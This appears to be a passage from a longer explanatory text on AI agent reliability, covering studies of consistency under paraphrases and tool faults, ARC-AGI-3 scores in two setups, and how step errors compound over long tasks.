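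Better evidence about leading systems comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web, running code and handling files, and on 26 τ-bench tasks, in which they helped airline customers. The researchers ran each task under several conditions:

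- Five runs of the unchanged task showed whether the agent gave consistent results.
- Five paraphrases changed the wording of the instructions.
- Simulated faults, such as timeouts and rejected credentials, occurred with a probability of 20%.
- Changes to the environment renamed arguments, reordered fields or altered formats.

Most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools failed or interfaces changed. Paraphrases hurt some models more than others, and the newest models were only modestly better than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that paraphrases caused more trouble than technical failures, which seem more serious.

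Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with paraphrases doing little harm and execution errors a great deal. The results for execution errors probably differ largely because Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time and gave the model only one turn to recover, while Rabanser and colleagues' agents met faults less often and had more chances to retry or find another way. The faults in Rabanser and colleagues' tests were also mostly visible, so their results don't contradict the finding that models struggle with silent errors. Misunderstanding a paraphrase at the start of a long task can affect many later calls, which a test of a single call can't show.

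The repeated runs exposed another problem. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks five times. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, while agent B solves every task in four runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but A solves 80 tasks in all five runs and B solves none. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

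where p is the share of runs that succeed. Agent A scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest models were not reliably better. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever they could, so deliberate randomness can't explain all of the variation. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and the researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The consistency formula gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy.

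Errors in the test don't seem to explain the weakness. Other researchers found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised accuracy and made the agents' confidence match their results better, but it did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. With only 26 tasks left, though, each one counts for almost four percentage points in a single run.

An unreliable agent would be safer if it could detect its own failures. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

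### Two scores for the same model

The study by Rabanser and colleagues does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Some of these have reached perfect or nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the Astra version of this model achieved that score with an adapter for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

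ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two setups differ, using results from an earlier Astra model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of making the model rely on its notes. The table shows the model's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

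| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. In the standard setup, it changed the score by up to 45 points, perhaps because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again.

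An experiment on an older model supports this explanation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's reasoning and summarised its history. The official software discarded the reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both changes, the model also wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show a gap in the same direction.

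The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's results in the two setups shows that the software around a model can greatly affect how well it carries out a long task. The setups give the model different information, while a paraphrase leaves everything it needs in place, so the gap isn't an effect of rewording the interface. A person who had to solve a puzzle from brief notes, with no memory of their earlier thinking, would probably also do worse. Neither setup gives the model a code interpreter, so the gap doesn't measure the value of such tools either.

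ARC Prize now reports both scores, because the standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For someone choosing a model for an application, the more useful score is the one from the setup that most resembles their own. The 100% score is also limited to games with fixed rules and no outside interference, so it doesn't measure how the model would handle a misleading web page or a weather tool that returns yesterday's data.

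### How errors add up in long tasks

The calculation for the Tower of Hanoi also applies to long tasks with tools. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes 50 steps without a failure only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). It can do better if it notices and repairs some of its failures. Let e be the chance that a step fails and r the share of failures that the agent repairs. Then for n steps,

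chance of completing the task = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

In the tests of silent errors on ToolMaze, agents that had received a warning recovered from 81% of single failures that produced an error message and about 28% of single silent failures. The next table uses these rates and a 1% chance of failure at each step.

| Number of steps | No recovery | 28% of failures repaired | 81% of failures repaired |
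|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 70% | 91% |
| 200 | 13% | 24% | 68% |

An agent would complete a 50-step task 91% of the time if all its errors were visible, compared with 70% if they were all silent. Better error messages could therefore help as much as a more accurate model. Over 50 steps, repairing 81% of failures has the same effect as reducing the failure rate from 1% to about 0.2%. The software can also do some of the repairs, as it did when it sent back calls with outdated names for correction.

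Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. Failures are often related, since the same misunderstanding can affect several steps. Repairs take time and can introduce new errors, and some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, are impossible to undo.

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) tests one way errors carry over from step to step. Its benchmark, FuncBenchGen, creates new tools for each test, so a model can't have seen them in training. Some tools need a value that another tool returns, so the model has to call them in a workable order and pass each value on correctly. The tools have random names, such as func_yep, that reveal nothing about what they do.

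When the software restated the values from earlier steps, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, which halved its failures without any training. Since GPT-5 had already received those values, it seems to have failed many tasks because it lost track of a value, not because it couldn't work out which tools to call. The effect may be smaller with real tools, whose names do more to help a model keep values apart.

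Agents can also keep such records themselves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its ideas about a game with a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once. The agent uses an open model, runs on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell how much the files contributed.

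A record helps only if it is correct, and an agent that saves a wrong rule may follow it for the rest of the task. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a code interpreter in a separate test, the model wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. Such a check can reveal a wrong rule before many moves depend on it. It works well in a game, where the next screen shows whether a prediction was right, but an agent that has issued a refund may not find out that the amount was wrong until the customer complains.
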